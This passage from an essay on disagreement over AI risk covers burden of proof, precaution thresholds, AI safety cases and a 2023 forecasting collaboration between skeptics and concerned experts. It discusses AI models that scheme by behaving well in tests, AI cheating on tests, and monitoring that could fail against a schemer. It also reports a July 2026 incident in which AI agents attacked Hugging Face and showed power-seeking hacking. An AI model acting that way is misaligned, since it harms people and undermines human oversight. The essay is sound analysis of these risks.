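3. It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways.
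5. This grows until humanity has lost control completely.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

If each step has a probability of 80% given the steps before it, all six together have a probability of only 26%.

But one can also break a good outcome into six steps. For example, developers have to choose the right training data, SGD has to find the intended goal, tests have to catch the failures, managers have to act on the tests, rivals have to be equally careful, and all this has to continue as AIs improve. At 80% each, the good outcome also comes to 26%. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the figures can't both be right, because they add up to 52% instead of 100%. At least one list must have the wrong numbers or include unnecessary steps. Either side can therefore make the other's claim look like the strong one by writing the list of steps it requires.

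Thorstad also argues part of the case himself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this aim and say whether it would do the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can understand the limits people leave unstated, but weak evidence about what the model would pursue, because a model that understood those limits without caring about them would probably have given the same answer.

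### Turns, priors and thresholds

People use "burden of proof" to mean different things. In a debate, it can be a rule about whose turn it is to give reasons. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described one burden of this kind that stays with whoever made the original claim and another that passes back and forth as each side answers the other. Under this rule, someone who says AI will be fine and someone who says it will kill everyone each have to support their claim, and someone who says they don't know has nothing to prove.

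The rule helps keep a discussion moving, but a claim can be true even if its defender fails to meet the burden of proof. The commenter under Ngo's post said that the people who dismissed AI risk in the early days often had terrible arguments, and took this as slight further evidence of the danger. But as Ngo had already pointed out, good criticisms often take a while to appear. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody finds a good objection within a few years if an argument is sound, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The lack of a good objection then favors the argument by only 1.5 to 1.

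Saying "the burden is on you" can also be a way of stating a prior. Someone who gives "AI will be fine" a prior of 1% needs evidence favoring it by 99 to 1 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 50% needs none. The commenter came close to saying this openly. They remarked that everyone's priors contain countless claims about what happens by default, and that a person whose prior makes AI takeover the default is justified, given that prior, in calling it the default. That is true, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to share the prior.

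Ngo could make the same argument for his own side. He suggested that someone who knows nothing about AI should start from the record of earlier technology, which is that "we build things that do what we want". The commenter called this "reference class tennis" and offered two other classes: invasive species, which often displace the species already there, and side effects, which most new technologies have had. When a claim about the burden of proof is really a prior, the two sides still have to decide which reference class to use.

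The third use of the phrase is about action. In 2007, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that theorists of argument had borrowed the burden of proof from the law too freely. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold that the evidence must pass. People who are only discussing whether something is true can adjust their degrees of belief, and often don't need a threshold.

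The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is therefore ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt p satisfies

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10

which means when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit. The juror hasn't changed their mind about what happened and still thinks the defendant probably did it.

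### When a precaution is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to AI, with the costs the other way round. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which otherwise happens with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C for certain. So the precaution is worth taking if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. A developer who thinks the chance of disaster is 0.5% should take the precaution, and should still believe there is a 99.5% chance it wasn't needed. It would be a mistake to infer that disaster is fairly likely from the fact that the precaution is justified.

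People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing widely about p. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming at 0.1% or less, and Carlsmith at about 25%. Suppose for simplicity that a schemer would certainly cause the loss and that 0.1% is Belrose and Pope's exact figure. Then all three should take a precaution if C/L is below 0.1%, and none should if it is above 25%. Their disagreement matters only for precautions in between, which include many of the ones people argue about.

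This also suggests a better reading of Thorstad's demand, which is that how strong an argument needs to be depends on what it is meant to justify. A weak argument is enough for a cheap research program or a few extra tests, but a worldwide halt to AI development would cost far more and so requires a much stronger one. Public concern matters only as a sign of how much people are spending.

Critics of precaution have several good replies, and the formula can accommodate most of them. One is that C may be large. If stopping AI development for ten years would delay important medical treatments, C might be 100 rather than 1, and the threshold rises to 10%. Precautions also don't always work. If this one prevents only a tenth of the danger, the threshold is ten times as high:

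p > C/(0.1 × L) = 1%

Both problems are worse for a company that acts alone, because it may lose its lead to a rival that builds the dangerous system anyway. OpenAI makes a similar point in arguing for rules that all developers would share (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

A precaution can also cause a disaster of its own. A pause might hand the lead to a more careless developer, or leave the world without an AI that could have stopped a pandemic. If the precaution costs 1, prevents a tenth of the danger, and has a 0.2% chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000, it is worth taking only if

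p × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1 + 0.002 × 1,000

or p > 3%. That is 30 times the original threshold, so Carlsmith would still take the precaution and Belrose and Pope would not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar objection to the precautionary principle in environmental law. Taken literally, he argues, it forbids everything, because regulation has risks too. Worst-case decision rules have the same difficulty if every option could end in catastrophe. "Better safe than sorry" is no help until someone has estimated the risks on both sides.

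Very small probabilities raise a different problem. C/L approaches zero as L grows, so a one-in-a-trillion danger would justify almost any expense if the imagined catastrophe were terrible enough. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 10^-12 from one of 10^-15, and for most such stories it is easy to invent another in which the precaution causes the catastrophe. Thorstad's insistence on an argument is most convincing here, since high stakes can't make up for having no reason to believe in the danger. But these problems don't arise at a probability of 25%, or really even at 0.1%, and people buy insurance against less likely events than that.

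### Who has to show that something is safe

Institutions can't wait for philosophers to agree on priors, so they set a default for cases where nobody has proved anything. American drug law shows how much the default matters. In 1937, an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But sales could normally begin if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, Congress reversed this default. A new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show that it is both safe and effective.

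The same agency regulates dietary supplements, but the burden of proof is reversed. Since 1994, companies have generally been able to sell supplements without approval, and the government has to prove that a product is unsafe before removing it. A pill with unknown effects could therefore be illegal to sell as a drug but legal as a supplement. These rules reflect a judgment about which mistakes are worse, as well as a good deal of lobbying. They don't imply that untested drugs are probably dangerous or that untested supplements are probably safe.

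AI developers have begun to accept something like the burden that drug companies bear, at least on paper. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process that requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. A model is supposed to stay at its current stage if nobody can make the argument for moving it to the next.

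The first of two important differences from drug approval is who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. So the company that has to make the case also judges whether it has succeeded. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organizations, including METR, are starting to evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This should make the evidence more trustworthy, but the burden of proof would shift much further if a bad assessment could stop a release.

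The other difference is that drug companies know roughly what they have to show, because the law requires well-controlled trials. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, since each new level of capability brings new complications. Its proposal for shared rules also leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

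It isn't clear what the equivalent of a drug trial would be for scheming. A drug that doesn't work will usually do no better than a placebo, but a schemer behaves as well in tests as an AI with the intended goal. If a safety case has to show from good behavior that a model isn't scheming, no amount of testing will be enough, so assigning the burden of proof this way in effect decides the outcome in advance.

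A safety case can avoid this problem by arguing that the model couldn't do much harm even if it were scheming. Then

P(disaster) = P(schemer) × P(disaster, given a schemer)

Suppose we will accept at most a 0.1% chance of disaster. Someone who gives scheming a probability of 25% needs to know that containment and monitoring would fail against a schemer less than 0.4% of the time. Someone who gives it 95% needs a failure rate below about 0.1%. Although their priors are very far apart, the second person's standard is only about four times as strict, and the same evidence about the safeguards could satisfy both. That evidence would have to be very good, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also supposed to be isolated.

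## When forecasters tried to settle the disagreement

A rule about the burden of proof doesn't change anyone's priors. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to bring those priors closer. It had people who disagreed about AI risk work on the question together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened.

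### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. In an earlier tournament, the skeptics had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants. Because the organizers looked for people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is.

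The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
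| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

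Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group's summary of the other's best arguments was similar to the other group's own. Lasting disagreement isn't unusual in this kind of project, called an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

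The participants repeated much of the dispute between the two starting pictures when they discussed goals. One skeptic expected AIs to pick up human values from human data, and a concerned participant answered that a system can mimic human behavior without copying the processes behind it. But the skeptics also used a counting argument for safety. They said that only a small part of the very large set of possible goals benefits from wiping out humanity. The concerned group said that most possible goals would benefit, because people use resources and might interfere. The concerned group was counting every goal that killing people would help to achieve, while the skeptics were counting only goals that call for killing people.

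### How much could the best question explain?

The participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They turned 37 of these into forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The organizers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

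The question that promised to bring people closest together was about dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, who were the median pair:

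| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes answer would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. On the study's logarithmic measure, learning the answer should remove 5.35% of their disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into about 1.2 points.

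Even that modest figure depends on whose forecast one uses. People who follow Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's own chances of a yes and a no, average 22.9%, which is where Yael began. By Yael's forecast, then, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The gap shrinks in the study because the calculation uses a probability of about 22% for a yes, a compromise between the two forecasts. This makes the reassuring answer more likely than Yael thinks it is.

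The same rule limits how much any question could be expected to change the skeptics' estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%.

Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and the concerned group from a change among five named alignment researchers. If at least three of those researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Learning whether the researchers had done so would, on average, push the median pair's estimates about 10% further apart.

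Other questions hardly changed either group's risk estimates. One was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or one of Hilbert's open problems, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. Skill at mathematics reveals little about an AI's goals, and the median skeptic's risk estimate was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. The median concerned participant's estimate was 20% if yes and about 24% if no.

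### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030, but events may already have answered one that bears on goals. It asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behavior, which could include hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so this looks like a yes if the model cost that much. The skeptics had given a yes a 5% chance, and the concerned group had given it 30%. The median skeptic expected a yes to raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the median concerned participant expected to go from 25% to 30%. These changes would widen the gap between the groups in percentage points but reduce the ratio between their estimates from 250 to 150.

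Another question asks whether an AI will forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several systems were already statistically level with superforecasters. However, the institute last collected human forecasts for the comparison in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

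*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is a first report on the 2022 tournament from which the skeptics came. It scored the 38 questions with known answers. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same rapid progress, but the evidence still clearly favors the experts' view of how fast AI would improve.

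Across all the resolved questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the experts and the other group were about equally accurate. People's short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so nobody can yet use this record to decide which group to trust about the risk by 2100.

### When shared evidence must bring people together

Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. By that theorem, the participants should have reached agreement just by comparing estimates. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and in this dispute people disagree about the priors themselves.

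Suppose two people with different priors watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain that their predictions will converge.

The condition covers facts about the whole series, so people can violate it without noticing. Suppose Maya is certain that a coin is fair, while Tom thinks it is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time. Maya can be certain that Tom will come to agree with her. But she gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 60%. If that is the coin's true frequency, Tom will learn it and Maya will keep predicting 50% forever.

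The theorem gives no timetable. A related result, which Sterkenburg proves in a few lines, limits the total cost of starting with a bad prior. The loss is the same as in the discussion of Solomonoff's prior, −log2(p) bits for giving probability p to what happened. Now take someone who spreads their belief over many hypotheses, with weight w(i) on hypothesis i, and predicts with the weighted average, or mixture. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole series of observations x is

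M(x) = the sum over all i of w(i) × P_i(x) ≥ w(i) × P_i(x)

because one term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the total. Taking −log2 of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis i + (−log2 w(i))

Someone who gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of 2^-30 (about one in a billion) will therefore never fall more than 30 bits behind someone who believed it from the start, even after a million observations.

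The doubter catches up sooner when the hypotheses' predictions differ more. Suppose the rest of the doubter's weight is on a rival that gives every observation a probability of 50%. If the true hypothesis gives 99% to each thing that happens, every observation provides almost one bit of evidence, and 31 of them bring the odds to even. If it instead gives 51% to one outcome each time, and that outcome happens 51% of the time, reaching even odds takes about 104,000 observations on average.

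### Why convergence can fail for AI goals

Hypotheses that predict the same observations lose the same number of bits, so those observations can't change their relative odds. Several kinds of motivation fit training equally well, and a schemer would behave differently only once it expected to succeed. Two people could therefore agree about every test result for years, as the theorem implies they should, and still disagree about what happens on the day the AI can take over. All 30 bits might be lost on that day. The bound applies only to forecasting scores, so it doesn't limit the harm a bad forecast could do.

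**Missing hypotheses.** The bound also compares the mixture only with hypotheses on its list. A hypothesis nobody has thought of has no weight, so no finite bound covers it. Two people who both leave it out may come to agree and both be wrong. They can reserve some probability for "something else", but that makes no specific predictions, so evidence can't easily raise or lower its probability.

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argues that when you become aware of a new possibility, it can be a mistake to make room for it by shrinking your old probabilities in proportion, which keeps the ratios between them the same. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying they had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise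 party. This should make an affair less likely relative to their just being good friends, because friendship now explains the visit much better.

The same can happen with AI goals. Suppose you think an AI with human-like motives would cheat on a test 5% of the time and an AI with arbitrary goals 40% of the time. A case of cheating then favors arbitrary goals by 8 to 1. Later somebody points out that people also cheat when a test is impossible and they badly want to pass, so you raise the 5% to 20%. The same case now favors arbitrary goals by only 2 to 1. The evidence is the same, but you had overlooked a reason that an AI with human-like motives might cheat.

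The 2023 participants often disagreed about how the answer to a question should change the estimated risk of catastrophe. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought that this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that it would show AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Shared evidence can therefore create a disagreement between people who started with the same estimate. If two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and one doubles the odds while the other halves them, they end up at 18% and 5%.

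Blake and Yael both treat a yes on dangerous abilities as evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Their forecasts imply that Yael considers a yes about 1.5 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while Blake considers it only 1.1 times as probable. At that rate, Blake would need more than 50 independent findings of the same strength to reach Yael's starting estimate.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem allows for different likelihoods, because in an endless series later observations keep testing them. But nobody can observe a long run of AI catastrophes to see which signs came first. The participants' likelihoods weren't very stable either. One question concerned two hypothetical AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour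 on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

### What a good test question needs

A useful question must address the point in dispute. The mathematics question was fairly clear, but neither picture of AI goals implies much about whether AI can prove theorems. Each view's prediction should also follow from its core claims. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that a theory may need extra assumptions before it predicts anything about an experiment designed for its rival. The theory's defenders then have little confidence in the prediction and can abandon it with little damage to the theory.

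Both sides also have to accept the judge. One of the 2023 questions asked whether experts chosen by the concerned group would judge that the alignment problem had a solution that works in principle. A yes would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% and left the median skeptic's unchanged. Both sides also need to read the question the same way. If it asks whether an AI will "resist being shut down", a worried person may imagine it fighting off a government, while a skeptic may imagine a technicality. Finally, people need to write down the probability of each answer under both hypotheses, including the one they reject, because the likelihood ratio depends on both.

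None of the 37 questions tested whether human text shapes a model's goals, but researchers could design one that does. They might pre-train two small models on the same text, apart from some added stories. Characters who collect stamps would usually admit their mistakes in one model's stories and hide them in the other's. Both models would then get the same post-training, which would make the assistant fond of stamps without ever rewarding or penalizing it for admitting a mistake. After that, both would go through a long period of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. At several points, the researchers would measure how often each model admits an error that no grader would have caught.

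If the human-like picture is right, the model that read about honest stamp collectors should own up more often, and much of that difference should remain after the reinforcement learning. If the arbitrary-goal picture is right, a model can learn about people from text without the text shaping its goals, so any early difference should shrink until it is no larger than the difference between two copies trained on the same stories.

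Suppose both sides agree that a lasting difference has a 70% probability if training produces human-like goals and a 10% probability if it produces arbitrary ones. Finding a lasting difference would then favor human-like goals by 7 to 1. Finding none would favor arbitrary goals by 3 to 1, because that result has a 90% probability if goals are arbitrary and 30% if they are human-like. Both sides would have to agree on these figures before the experiment. Otherwise, someone who expects alien goals could explain a lasting difference afterward by saying that an agent with alien goals was playing the role of a stamp collector.
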